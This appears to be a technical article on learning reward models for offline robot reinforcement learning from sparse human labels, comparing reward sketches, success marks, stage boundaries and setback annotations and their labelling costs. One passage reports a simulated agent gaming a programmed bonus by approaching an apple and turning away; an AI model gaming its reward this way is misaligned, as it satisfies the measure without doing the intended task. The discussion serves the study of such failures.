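# Training reward models from sparse human labels on stored robot episodes

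## Stored robot episodes, missing rewards and the label budget

Laboratory robots record many hours of camera images, sensor readings and actions. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods that trains a machine by scoring its behaviour, could use these recordings if every moment had a score, but the recordings come without scores. One remedy is to have people score a small share of the recordings and train a neural network, the reward model, on their scores. The network then scores the rest. Human time is scarce, so the practical question is how much each hour of scoring improves the accuracy of the rewards and the robot's performance at its task.

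### One task and its vocabulary

*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019), from the AI laboratory DeepMind, includes a task in which a robot arm over a basket of red, green and blue objects must put the green block on the red one. One attempt, from start to stop, is an episode. The robot acted ten times a second for at most 20 seconds, so an episode has up to 200 timesteps, each with its images, sensor readings and the action taken.

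A policy is the rule that turns what the robot observes into its next action. Here it is a neural network with camera images going in and gripper movements coming out. A reward is a number attached to a timestep. The simplest reward for stacking is 1 whenever the green block rests on the red one and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. If the green block settles at timestep 121 and stays put through timestep 200, the return is 80; if it settles at timestep 161, the return is 40; if the robot drops it on the floor of the basket, 0. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy π with the highest expected return:

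J(π) = E [ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the situation at timestep t, aₜ is the action, r is the reward, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that can make later rewards count for less. E is the average over the episodes that the policy would produce. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the reward function defines what the machine should do, and the learning algorithm finds a way to do it. A mistake in the reward function therefore changes the task. If hovering with the green block above the red one earns as much reward as letting go, a policy can score just as well without releasing the block.

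A demonstration is an episode in which a person steers the robot, in DeepMind's case with a six-axis mouse or a virtual-reality controller. About 15% of the demonstrations in the DeepMind data end in failure. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy demonstrations directly, without rewards, but it needs many good demonstrations of the right task and cannot use failures or data from other tasks. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) reports that, on a simulated arm, cloned policies reached between a third and two thirds of the score that reinforcement learning reached with the true rewards.

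In ordinary, online reinforcement learning, the policy acts, learns from what happened, and acts again. Offline reinforcement learning trains the policy entirely from a stored dataset. This suits robotics, where each new hour of experience takes an hour on a real machine and can damage it. But the policy may come to favour actions that the stored data hardly contain, and because the robot does not move during training, no trial exposes the error. Levine and colleagues call this problem distributional shift and count it among the central difficulties of offline reinforcement learning.

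### Why the recordings carry no rewards

In a video game or simulator, the program has access to the state of the world and can look up the score. On a real robot, scoring the outcome can itself be a hard perception problem, as *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) points out. The computer receives joint angles, forces and pixels, but no sensor detects whether the green block is stacked on the red one. To get that signal, a programmer has to write code that finds both blocks in the images, handles cases where the gripper hides one of them, and checks that the green block rests on the red one and that the gripper has let go.

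None of that code helps with lifting a cloth. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists what earlier projects had installed to obtain rewards: thermal cameras to track fluids, motion capture to track objects, and accelerometers to tell whether a door was open. Each new task needs its own apparatus. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) observes that many successes in real-world robotics stayed inside instrumented laboratories for this reason. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still describes designing rewards by hand as work that grows with every added task.

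Rewards are even harder to obtain for stored episodes. An accelerometer fitted to a door today can't measure how the door moved when a robot opened it last year. Episodes that already have rewards may also need new ones, because an episode can be useful for several tasks and each task needs its own reward. For example, a recording of the arm lifting the green block shows the first half of stacking, but even a perfect lifting reward would be the wrong reward for a stacking policy.

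People can see at a glance whether the block is on top. Singh and colleagues note that judging an outcome is often easier than writing a program to judge it. But they also note that a single training run on a real robot can pass through tens or hundreds of thousands of states, far too many to judge by hand. The compromise is to label a few states and let a model generalise to the rest.

### From recording to policy and back

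The procedure that Cabi and colleagues set out runs in a loop.

1. **Record.** An operator demonstrates the new task. The demonstrations join a permanent store of everything the robots have done, including work on other tasks, random movement and failed attempts.
2. **Label a few episodes.** Annotators give every timestep of a chosen episode a value between 0 and 1 by drawing a curve under the video.
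3. **Fit a reward model.** A network learns to predict reward from images and sensor readings, mainly by reproducing the order in which annotators ranked the timesteps of an episode.
4. **Relabel everything.** The model assigns a predicted reward to each timestep in the store, including episodes from before anyone had thought of the task.
5. **Train a policy** on the relabelled store by offline reinforcement learning.
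6. **Run the policy** on the robot. Its episodes, called rollouts, go into the store as well.
7. **Label again.** Annotators label some of the rollouts, especially those where the model gave high rewards to useless behaviour, and the loop returns to step 3.

The team typically did two or three rounds of annotation and training for each task. Annotators first labeled randomly chosen demonstrations, then mostly the robot's own attempts, because a new policy reaches situations that no demonstration had shown.

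The relabelling in step 4 takes no human time, however large the store, so the annotation effort per task stays fixed as the data grow. But it also spreads any error the model learned from a thousand episodes to tens of thousands.

### The founding case in numbers

This approach began with DeepMind's 2019 system. Cabi and colleagues used two parts of their stored recordings, one with rigid coloured objects (about 37,900 episodes, 193 hours) and one with a soft ball, a rope and a cloth (about 36,500 episodes, 191 hours). The last column below counts every labelled episode as a full 20 seconds, so its figures are upper limits.

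| Task | Labelled episodes | Stored episodes | Share labelled | Labelled video, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack green on red | 1,201 | about 37,900 | 3.2% | 6.7 hours |
| Lift green | 894 | about 37,900 | 2.4% | 5.0 hours |
| Lift cloth | 585 | about 36,500 | 1.6% | 3.3 hours |

Stacking and lifting share the same 37,900 episodes. Only the labels and the reward model differ, so a second task needs new labels but no new episodes. About a tenth of the labelled episodes went to validation, which leaves about 1,080 for fitting the stacking model.

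Most of the stored episodes took little effort to collect. About 13,100 of the rigid-object episodes came from a script that moved the gripper to random places and opened and closed it at random times. Only about 600 were complete human demonstrations of lifting or stacking. Relabelling the bulk of the store was still worthwhile, because policies trained only on episodes of their own task failed almost every trial on the robot.

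Cabi and colleagues fitted a new reward model to each task, but many methods now build on large pretrained models. The survey by Liang and colleagues covers 114 such methods, many of which judge a task from a description in words. Human labels are now often used first to train a shared model and then to adapt it to a particular task. *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) pretrains one reward model on 200 mostly short tasks, then adapts it to a long assembly task with as few as 15 labelled episodes. Human labelling is still needed. For *Event2Reward* (2026), people inspected about 100,000 raw robot records by hand, and ten annotators labelled 8,146 episodes from a single source.

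### What different labels tell the learner

Konyushkova and colleagues contrast scoring every timestep with giving a single verdict on the whole episode. Timestep labels are laborious, but they show when things went well. A success label on a stacking episode takes a moment to give, but it establishes only that the green block was on the red one at some point in the episode. The learner has to infer which timesteps mattered.

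A verdict on a whole episode can still yield a reward for every timestep. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) do this in *π*0.6*, a Physical Intelligence system that folds laundry and makes espresso. Every timestep before the last gets a reward of −1, and the last gets 0 if the episode succeeded or a large penalty if it failed. In a successful episode, the rewards from any point onward add up to minus the number of steps left, and a second network learns to predict that number from the images. If the robot drops the green block, picks it up and stacks it after all, each timestep of the drop gets −1, the same as each timestep of the careful approach before it. The network can learn that a dropped block means a longer wait, but only by seeing many episodes in which blocks fall. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a verdict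 at the end does not separate actions that advance the task from actions that change nothing or undo earlier work, and that the problem grows with the length of the task.

Having more episodes can compensate for labels that mark only whether each episode succeeded. In the simulated tasks of Konyushkova and colleagues, 200 to 300 successful demonstrations without timestep labels worked about as well as 20 to 50 with them. The comparison doesn't show how much annotation time either option would take, because the simulator supplied the labels and nobody timed a human annotator.

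Comparisons are the other common form of input. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watches two short segments of behaviour and picks the better one, and the algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain the choices. People therefore don't have to assign numerical scores. A comparison shows which of two stacking attempts was better, but not by how much, when the worse one went wrong, or whether either succeeded. Singh and colleagues add that comparing is hard early in training, when every attempt may be equally bad. A curve drawn over one 200-step episode puts up to 19,900 pairs of timesteps in order. These pairs overlap heavily and carry far less information than their number suggests, but they show where in the episode progress occurred.

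### What the same hours can buy

A label budget is the amount of annotation a project can obtain, counted in episodes, timesteps or hours of labeling. Hours reflect the effort best, because an episode can take seconds or most of an afternoon to label. Cao and colleagues timed 12 annotators on 100 episodes. Giving numerical progress scores took 2.6 minutes per minute of video. Marking only where each part of the task ends took 1.1 minutes, and marking faulty stretches as well took 1.5.

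At the rate for numerical scores, labelling the 6.7 hours of stacking video would have taken about 17 hours of human work. This estimate is rough because it applies one project's rate to another's video, but it implies about 230 timesteps a minute, which fits the "hundreds of frames" a minute that Cabi and colleagues give for their own tool. Scoring the entire 193 hours for one task would have taken about 500 hours.

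If those 17 hours were spent only on marking boundaries, they would cover nearly 16 hours of video, more than twice as many episodes. But the labels would be less detailed. Marks at the grasp and the placement would miss a block that slipped and was caught in between. The fastest type of label also differs between studies. Boundaries were the fastest option for Cao and colleagues, but the slower one in *ARM* (2026), where five annotators labeled 100 samples in an eight-hour shift when locating boundaries and 250 when choosing between forward, backward and no change. *RoboAtom* (2026) puts the cost of marking the exact start and end of every action at about 100 US dollars per hour of video, even with an AI model proposing the segments first.

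Checking labels uses the same budget as making them. In the study by Cao and colleagues, two reviewers checked each annotation, and about a quarter of the numerical scores needed revision, compared with 4% of the boundaries. In *RoboGaze* (2026), annotators marked errors in generated robot videos to a tenth of a second, which took roughly 24 times the length of the video. The work on 914 clips took about 456 hours, including two independent passes, an audit, resolving disagreements and other work. A single pass took about 122 hours, so the same time would have covered almost four times as many clips if each had been labelled once and not checked.

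## Scoring each moment directly: reward curves and success marks

Cabi and colleagues have annotators draw the scores as a curve, because typing one for each of the 200 timesteps in a full stacking episode would be far too slow. They call the method reward sketching and the finished curve a reward sketch.

### Drawing a curve under the video

The annotator sees the video of one episode above an empty chart, with time on the horizontal axis and reward from 0 to 1 on the vertical axis. Moving the cursor sideways scrubs through the video as the annotator draws a line across the chart. The line's height at each timestep becomes the reward label for that timestep. In a stacking episode, the line might stay low while the gripper approaches, climb as the arm carries the green block to the red one, fall if the block slips, and finish high.

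A green band at the top of the chart marks success, and the line may enter it only at timesteps where the green block is on the red one. A sketch therefore records both which moments are better than others and when the task is done. When fitting their reward model, Cabi and colleagues counted every value above 0.85 as a success.

At the reported speed of hundreds of frames a minute, annotating a full stacking episode takes a minute or less. At 600 frames a minute, it takes 20 seconds, the same length as the episode. The annotator thinks about a few moments, such as the grasp, the lift and a slip, and most of the reward values come from drawing the curve between them.

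### Agreement on order, disagreement on scale

Cabi and colleagues found that annotators largely agree on which timesteps of an episode are better than others, but often differ in the scale of their curves. The table shows two invented sketches of one stacking episode at six timesteps.

| Timestep | What is happening | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Gripper moves towards the green block | 0.05 | 0.20 |
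| 60 | Gripper holds the green block | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 90 | Green block hangs above the red one | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 110 | Green block has slipped back into the basket | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 150 | Green block hangs just above the red one | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 180 | Green block rests on the red one, gripper open | 0.95 | 0.90 |

A and B put all 15 pairs of the six timesteps in the same order, and both mark only the last timestep as a success. But none of their values match, and they differ by 0.16 on average.

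A network trained to reproduce these numbers gets conflicting targets. The image at timestep 60 has a target of 0.30 from A and 0.50 from B, and the image doesn't show who drew each curve. Under a squared-error penalty, the best prediction is 0.40, which neither annotator gave. Cabi and colleagues therefore fit mainly the order of the timesteps.

The scale also affects how much a policy gains by releasing the block. Suppose the robot either holds the green block just above the red one for 100 timesteps or leaves it stacked for 100 timesteps. The total rewards are 65 and 95 on A's scale, but 80 and 90 on B's. A policy trained on B's scores therefore gains little by letting go, and the block might fall. Ranking stacked above held doesn't determine how large the difference should be. The success band helps by giving annotators one fixed point in common.

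Grading studies suggest that practice and clear criteria can bring annotators' scales closer together. For *RoboJudge* (2026), annotators scored generated robot videos from 1 to 5. In the first practice round, two annotators gave the same score 32.8% of the time. After four rounds with feedback, this rose to 52.9%, and 92.1% of pairs were within one point. *Eval-Actions* (2026) reports much closer agreement among ten experts who graded whole robot episodes from 1 to 10. Each expert's ranking correlated at 0.91 with the consensus of the others, and a stricter measure that also penalises differences in scale came to 0.88. The experts knew whether each attempt had succeeded and had to consider completion first in ambiguous cases, which probably made their grades more similar. Neither study involved drawing curves over time.

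### Tasks that do not fit a curve

Sketching works when a person can look at two moments and tell which is further along in the task. Cabi and colleagues expect trouble with walking, where the legs return to the same postures at every stride and no posture is nearer the goal than another. They also expect trouble with tasks where variable speed matters, since a single frame doesn't show how fast the robot is moving.

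Tasks with several goals in a row pose a different problem. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to eat apples in a simulated 3D world, where an apple vanishes when the agent gets close enough. Contractors drew reward curves that rose as the agent neared the closest visible apple and fell to zero when it vanished. A policy that maximises this reward can be expected to stop just short of an apple and stay there, because eating it ends the reward.

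To fix this, the team programmed a bonus of 100 points that the agent got whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 timesteps, as happens when an apple vanishes. Sometimes the agent triggered the bonus by approaching an apple and turning sharply away. Rahtz and colleagues concluded that a task with several stages needs either a separate curve for each stage or one curve that covers them all. The single curve requires the annotator to remember everything that has happened so far in the episode.

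### What ten hours of sketching produced

The same project is one of the few with a record of how long the sketches took. The contractors watched clips generated by a video-prediction network, not robot recordings. Each clip was 50 frames long and was generated from simulated movement in the apple world. First-round clips showed random movements, and second-round clips showed movements that an early reward model had scored very high or very low.

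| Round | Sketches | Reward values | Annotator time | Values per hour | Time per sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | about 20,000 | 8 hours | 2,500 | 58 seconds |
| Second | 200 | about 5,000 | 2 hours | 2,500 | 36 seconds |

The last two columns follow from the others, but they conflict with the paper's figure of about 90 seconds per sketch. At that pace, the 700 sketches would have taken 17.5 hours instead of 10, so the true rates may be lower.

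A rate of 2,500 values an hour is about 42 a minute, far below the hundreds that Cabi and colleagues report. Part of the gap arises because contractors were told to go over each curve several times until it looked right, and could spend up to two minutes on each video. The clips were also blurry, and each covered less than a second of movement, because the simulated world ran at about 60 timesteps a second. Fifty timesteps of the DeepMind robot last five seconds. The number of values is therefore a poor measure of how much behaviour an annotator has judged.

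A labelling budget depends heavily on which of these rates is used. At 36 to 58 seconds per sketch, labelling the 1,201 stacking episodes would take 12 to 19 hours, consistent with the 17 hours implied by Cao and colleagues' timings. At 2,500 values an hour, it would take 96 hours. Time per sketch is probably the better guide because a longer curve takes little extra time to draw, though a 20-second episode contains more events than a one-second clip.

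Twenty contractors spent 160 hours steering through the simulated world to provide training data for the video-prediction network. Sketching rewards took only about 6% of the total human time.

### Cheaper marks and what they leave out

Konyushkova and colleagues label each timestep only by whether the task is solved at that moment. A timestep where it is solved is a success frame. If the green block settles and stays put, one mark labels the whole episode, with 0 before the mark and 1 from there on. They point out that this makes reward prediction a classification problem, and it removes disagreements over scale. But the label no longer distinguishes between unfinished moments, so a green block held a centimetre above the red one gets the same 0 as a green block on the floor of the basket.

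That loss is greatest where successes are rare. Rahtz and colleagues repeated their experiment with three labels in place of curves: good when the agent ate an apple, unsafe near a hazard, and neutral otherwise. Only about 10 of the 500 clips in the first round showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had few examples of the goal. The resulting agent ate barely one apple per episode, while the agent trained on sketches averaged two out of three in the version of the world with a cliff edge. The sketch-trained agent also had the programmed bonus, so the difference is not due to the curves alone. A robot dataset with hundreds of demonstrations has many more successes to mark.

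Marking when success begins is also less reliable than it looks. The annotators for *RoboGaze* agreed fairly well on whether a clip contained a failure (0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though agreement dropped to 0.63 on clips longer than 80 seconds. When they marked the same physically implausible event, their time spans overlapped by only about half.

A single cut-off for each data source can replace timestep labels on successful demonstrations. Operators often leave the recording running after the task is done. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) combined more than a million episodes from dozens of sources and needed to know where the useful part of each episode ended. For each source, they marked the frame where the task was complete in ten episodes, chose a share of episode length by which nine of the ten had finished, and applied that cut-off to every episode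 from the source. This took at most two minutes per source. Most cut-offs fell between 80% and 95% of an episode's length, with one as early as 70%. One source's 95% cut-off covers 216,911 episodes.

Progress rises in a straight line with time from the start to the cut-off. In the invented episode, this would hide the slip at timestep 110 and give the falling block more reward than the firm grasp before it. The straight line also makes no sense for failed attempts, because it assumes that the robot finishes. A shared cut-off works only if operators stop recording at about the same point after completion. The DeepMind stacking episodes normally run for 200 timesteps whatever happens, so the block may settle at timestep 121 in one and 161 in another. A 95% cut-off, at timestep 190, would be wrong for both, so an annotator would have to mark each episode separately. *ROBOMETER* had a similar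 problem with a source of 108,118 episodes whose stopping times were erratic, and used those episodes only to compare attempts.

The coarsest option is one grade for the whole episode. For *PROVE* (2026), an evaluation method for mobile robots, a second annotator relabelled 1,000 attempts as success or failure and agreed with the first on 95.4% of them. A single grade doesn't show when things went right, and it can be unclear which moment it describes. In some of the *ROBOMETER* data, a robot makes partial progress and then undoes it before the recording stops, but the human score still credits the progress. A network that learns to associate that score with the last frame will reward a state in which the progress has been lost.

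### Binary success against graded progress

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested which type of episode grade makes the best training reward on three simulated manipulation tasks. They labelled each episode in three ways: 1 for success and 0 for failure, a continuous progress score from 0 to 1, and that score sorted into five levels. For each type, they trained a vision-language model, a network that takes video and text as input, to predict the label from the video of the whole episode. They then used its predictions as rewards to improve a policy that had already learned from demonstrations, and ran each condition three times.

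Policies trained on either kind of predicted progress improved nearly as fast as one trained on the true success signal. Policies trained on predicted success did much worse. Five levels of progress worked about as well as a continuous score. Lee and colleagues present these results as learning curves, without a table of final success rates.

The true signal in this experiment was also binary, and it worked best, so the weakness lay in the learned success predictions rather than in using a yes-or-no reward. One plausible reason is that a wrong success prediction reverses the reward for the whole episode, while a wrong progress prediction may be off by only one level.

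Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in trials on a real robot arm. They trained policies on two tasks with rewards from three sources and tested each policy 20 times.

| Reward during training | Move toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, before this training | 5% | 10% |
| Person, success or failure | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B, grades from 1 to 5 | 50% | 80% |
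| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, grades from 1 to 5 | 10% | 45% |

The binary human verdicts beat both sets of graded predictions, though with 20 trials per cell, the gap on the drawer is only two attempts. The verdicts also took little work to give. Training ran for 6,000 timesteps in episodes of at most 70, so the person judged at least 86 episodes per task.

The simulated comparison has a serious limitation as a guide to annotation budgets, because the simulator supplied all the labels. Lee and colleagues chose five levels partly because people can apply them more consistently than a continuous score, but they did not measure this. Figures from *RoboJudge* and *PROVE* suggest that people apply five levels less consistently than a success-or-failure label: trained annotators gave the same 1-to-5 score about half the time, compared with 95.4% agreement on success or failure. The two projects used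 different videos and criteria, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The experiment also tested only grades for whole episodes, and the simulated robot practised during training, so it does not show whether a reward curve over every timestep works better than success frames in offline reinforcement learning.

### What the instructions must settle first

Annotators sometimes disagree about the task more than the video, and written instructions can resolve those disagreements in advance. *ACAP* (2026), which uses human progress curves to evaluate robot policies, assigns fixed scores to milestones, such as 25% for each of four flowers released into a vase. Rahtz and colleagues fixed the heights of their curves on a scale from −10 to 10: 0 with no apple in view, 2.5 for a distant apple, 5 for a close one, 10 for one within reach, and −10 near a hazard. The heights still varied between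 sketches, mainly because distances were hard to judge in blurry video. To find the worst sketches, the team trained a small reward model on all of them and checked the ones it fitted least well.

**When success begins.** In stacking, success could begin when the green block touches the red one, when the gripper opens, or when the gripper has moved away and the block stays put. At ten timesteps a second, each second of difference changes ten labels per episode. Lee and colleagues treat a gripper that is still holding a correctly placed object as a minor shortfall, worth 4 out of 5, but the object must be in place. In one of their trials, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 wrongly gave full marks when the robot held the toy monkey above the towel. The end of a recording doesn't show when success began, since most operators in the *ROBOMETER* data kept recording until the arm had moved at least partly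 back to its resting position.

**Whether a dropped object loses credit.** Annotator A subtracts 0.45 when the green block slips, and annotator B subtracts 0.35. Under Cao and colleagues' rule for assembly tasks, a dropped screw loses all progress on inserting that screw, but the parts already assembled keep their credit. The right rule depends partly on the reward model. Cabi and colleagues' network has no memory of earlier frames, so it can't distinguish a green block that has just fallen from one that the robot never picked up. If annotators lower the score to punish the drop, two nearly identical images get different labels. For such a network, it is safer to have annotators score the current situation, however the robot got there. Milestones also need a rule for lost progress, because a flower may fall out of the vase after the annotator has credited it.

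**Blocked views.** Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to draw 0 when the video was too blurry to follow, and to treat a doubtful apple as absent. On their scale 0 was neutral, with hazards far below it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same instruction would give a blocked view the worst possible score. Because the gripper has to cover part of the green block to grasp it, the reward model could then learn to penalise grasping. The annotators for *PROVE* instead judged the final frames from several cameras and could replay the whole attempt if they were unsure. Lee and colleagues reject an episode if the details that decide success are not visible. With timestep labels, an annotator can leave the hidden stretch blank and keep the rest of the curve.

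## Marking stages and setbacks, and computing rewards from the marks

In several projects from 2025 and 2026, annotators mark events instead of drawing curves. They note when a stage of the task ends or when the robot drops something, and a fixed rule turns these marks into a progress label for every timestep. The rule assigns values the same way in every episode, so annotators don't have to decide whether holding the green block is worth 0.30 or 0.50. The quality of the rewards depends on the rule as much as on the annotator.

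### Why elapsed time is a poor substitute

The simplest rule, which *ROBOMETER* applies to demonstrations, is that progress rises in a straight line with time. This does little harm in a short task such as picking up a cup, but it fails when a stage takes much longer in one episode than in another. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of robots folding T-shirts. Flattening a shirt can take a few movements or many, depending on how it landed, so a fully flattened shirt can get any label from 0.2 to 0.8.

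Suppose one operator has the shirt flat after 16 seconds of an 80-second episode, and another after 140 seconds of a 200-second episode. The two images look almost the same, but labeling by the fraction of time elapsed gives the first 0.20 and the second 0.70. As with annotators' conflicting scales, a network fitted to both would predict the average, 0.45, which is wrong for either episode.

Elapsed time also never falls, so it cannot show setbacks such as the slip of the green block. A reward based on rising progress would then reinforce the movement that lost the block. *Event2Reward* was a response to this problem.

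### Stage boundaries

Chen and colleagues had annotators watch the overhead video and record the first and last frame of each stage. Their rule gives each stage a fixed share of the total progress, equal to the average share of episode time that the stage takes across the dataset. Within a stage, progress rises in a straight line:

y(t) = C + α · (t − s) / (e − s)

Here s and e are the first and last frames of the current stage, α is its average share of the episode's time, and C is the sum of the shares of all earlier stages. In 500 shirt-folding episodes, grabbing the shirt took 5% of the time on average, moving it to the centre 5%, flattening it 25%, folding it 55% and putting it away 10%. A shirt that has just become flat therefore gets 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.35, whether flattening took 8 seconds or 130.

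More stages mean more marks per episode. Besides the 500 episodes with five stages, Chen and colleagues had 200 with eight, in which annotators split the folding into five separate motions. They tested the resulting reward models on 36 robot attempts, divided equally into successes, partial successes and failures. The model trained on the five-stage episodes classified 32 attempts correctly, the model trained on the eight-stage episodes classified 20, and a model trained on both classified 35. The five-stage set was larger and also covered more varied situations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of stages. But it does suggest that marking finer stages isn't worthwhile if it leaves annotators time for fewer episodes.

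Within a stage, the rule still relies on elapsed time, so the label keeps climbing even if the robot crumples the shirt halfway through folding and starts again. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by discarding every episode that contained a serious mistake or lacked a stage, which left no real setbacks in the reward model's labelled data. To imitate setbacks, they played parts of the videos backwards during training. A reversed clip can show a shirt unfolding neatly, but not a sleeve slipping out of the gripper. Without the reversed clips, the model sorted 30 attempts correctly instead of 35.

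### Marking setbacks without scoring them

Learning from real mistakes requires labeling them, and the hard part is deciding how much progress each one undoes. An annotator can see that a dropped block is a setback, but the sketches differed on questions like whether the setback is 0.35 or 0.45.

For *ARM*, annotators compare two moments of an episode and choose one of three labels: +1 if the robot has advanced, 0 if nothing has changed, and −1 if it has lost ground. A model learns to predict these labels for successive moments and also to recognise the completed task. Progress is the running total of the predicted labels, fixed at 1 on completion. Slow and faulty episodes can stay in the dataset, and so can fragments that begin in the middle of a task. (The trained model can also label further episodes by itself.)

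The running total misstates progress if every label carries the same weight, because a brief adjustment then lowers it as much as a disaster that takes equally long. In a towel-folding episode shown in the paper, one second labelled −1 lowers progress by 1/65 of the task, from 86.15% to 84.62%. In the stacking episode, the arm carries the green block for three seconds, from timestep 60 to timestep 90, and receives three labels of +1. If the block then fell back into the basket within a second, it would receive one label of −1, and the total would still be two steps above its value at timestep 60. Cao and colleagues raise the same objection and add the opposite one, that a long spell of −1 labels can push progress below the level justified by work that is still intact.

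The annotators for *Event2Reward* mark the event, the stretch of video in which it happens and a reference moment before it. They do not specify the size of the loss. The type of event determines which moments must score higher than which others. The stacking examples in this table are invented.

| Event | Example | What the predicted progress must do |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | The gripper misses the green block several times, then grasps it | Stay close to its level before the stall |
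| Regression and recovery | The block slips and the gripper picks it up again | Be lower during the loss than before the slip and after the recovery |
| No further progress | The arm holds the block above the red one until the recording stops | Not rise above the last state reached |
| Unrecovered regression | The block falls and stays in the basket | Be lower after the fall than before it |

The definitions depend on what has happened to the objects, not on how the arm moves. A missed grasp is not a regression, because the robot had no grasp to lose, and renewed movement is not a recovery until the lost state has returned. These orderings have no numerical values, so the network gets its scale from elapsed-time labels on successful episodes without any marked event. In simulation, policies learned better from both types of label together than from either alone.

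*Event2Reward* also reports how well a vision-language model and people agree on such marks. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, annotated 8,146 episodes from the RoboArena collection, and human annotators labelled the same episodes without seeing its answers. The model and the annotators chose the same main category for 7,133 episodes, or 87.56%. That figure doesn't measure agreement on the timing of events. About nine in ten of the episodes were failures, for which the scheme has only two categories, so a good deal of agreement would occur by chance.

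Third reviewers examined 1,370 episodes in which the versions conflicted or left something undecided. They chose the human version in 1,079 and the machine version in 230. An audit of the episodes they had not examined found errors in about 3%. These figures imply that the human version survived review in roughly 94% of all episodes and the machine version in roughly 83%.

*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the labeling to one mark per mistake. The annotator marks when the robot or its operator starts to correct the error, such as when the gripper turns back for the fallen block. Annotators would differ over when the error began and when the recovery was complete, as they did for *RoboGaze*. The start of the correction is easier to see, and an operator can often flag it while recording.

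The rule treats this moment as a low point. States a short time before or after it must score higher than states closer to it, and pairs further from the mark count for less. Outside these neighbourhoods, successful episodes keep their elapsed-time labels. Qin and colleagues used 30 annotated episodes for each of four tasks and tested on 20 others. Their model scored the state before a mistake above the state at the correction in 74% of comparisons, while three models trained without such marks did so in 9% to 33%. All four models scored the recovered state above the state at the correction in 83% to 97% of comparisons, but this test was easier because even a model that had learned only to count time would pass it.

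In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang et al., 2026), annotators again give numbers, but only at selected frames. HELP is a system in which two people supervise twelve robots, and its reward model has to separate useful stretches of the robots' own attempts from idle and harmful ones. An annotator first writes a plan that divides the task into milestones from 0% to 100%, then marks each frame where the situation changes, an error occurs or progress changes direction, and gives it a signed percentage. A negative value, which a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't allow, means that the robot has made things worse than they were at the start, for example by working on the wrong object.

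The dataset has 375,172 such points on 28,167 videos, about 13 per video, and progress falls at least once in 38% of the videos. Each point also has written descriptions of the state and the action, an explanation of the score, an analysis of success or failure, and a plan for correction. Where robot movement data exist, software proposes frames for the annotator to accept, move or delete. The task plan gives annotators a common scale for successful steps, but they still have to judge how much to lower the score for a failed grasp or a dropped object.

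### Grana: boundaries and faulty stretches together

Cao and colleagues let a rule decide the size of the loss. Annotators make three kinds of marks:

- the boundary at which each subtask ends;
- whether the subtask ended in success or failure;
- any stretch in which the robot performed badly.

A bad stretch is either *suboptimal*, when the robot works poorly without losing progress, or *regressed*, when it physically undoes progress in the current subtask. For example, a stretch is suboptimal if the gripper holds a screw misaligned, and regressed if it drops the screw. Cao and colleagues call everything unmarked *nominal*.

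Progress over the whole task is

P = (k + p) / K

where K is the number of subtasks, k is the number already completed and p is the progress within the current one, from 0 to 1. Assembling their model airplane has nine subtasks, and the seventh is inserting a screw. With six subtasks complete and the seventh half done, progress is 6.5/9, or 0.72. If the screw drops, p returns to 0 and progress falls to 6/9, or 0.67. It rises again as the robot retries, and reaches 7/9, or 0.78, when the screw is in. The six finished subtasks keep their credit throughout.

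The rule for how p rises between the marks divides each subtask into attempts, with a new attempt starting after every regressed stretch. It has three steps.

1. **Set the end value.** An attempt that reaches the subtask boundary ends at 1 if the subtask succeeded and at 0 if it failed. An attempt that a setback interrupts ends at a cap, or at a proportionally lower value if it was too short to have reached the cap.
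2. **Divide the rise.** A second of nominal work earns 20 times as much as a second of suboptimal work.
3. **Reset.** During a regressed stretch p is 0, and the next attempt starts from there.

The factor of 20 matters in episodes with long struggles. Suppose a successful insertion has 8 seconds of nominal work and 8 seconds of misalignment without a drop. The nominal part gets 160 of 168 units, about 0.95 of the subtask, and the misaligned part gets 0.05. Linear interpolation between the subtask's boundaries would give each part 0.50.

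For the screw, Cao and colleagues set the cap at 0.95 and the time needed to reach it at 9 seconds. In their example recording, the screw slips after 8.33 seconds, so the first attempt ends at 0.95 × 8.33/9 = 0.88.

| Time in subtask | What happens | p | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Six subtasks are complete | 0 | 0.667 |
| 8.3 s, just before the slip | The screw is close to the hole | 0.88 | 0.764 |
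| 8.3 to 27.3 s | The screw is lost; the robot fetches the drill, brings it to the empty hole and returns it | 0 | 0.667 |
| 32.3 s | The second attempt is half over | 0.50 | 0.722 |
| 37.2 s | The screw is in | 1 | 0.778 |

The robot stays busy for the 19 seconds after the slip, and a reward based on elapsed time would have counted all of them as progress. Grana's rule gives no reward for that time, because the robot is carrying the drill to an empty hole, which doesn't get a screw inserted.

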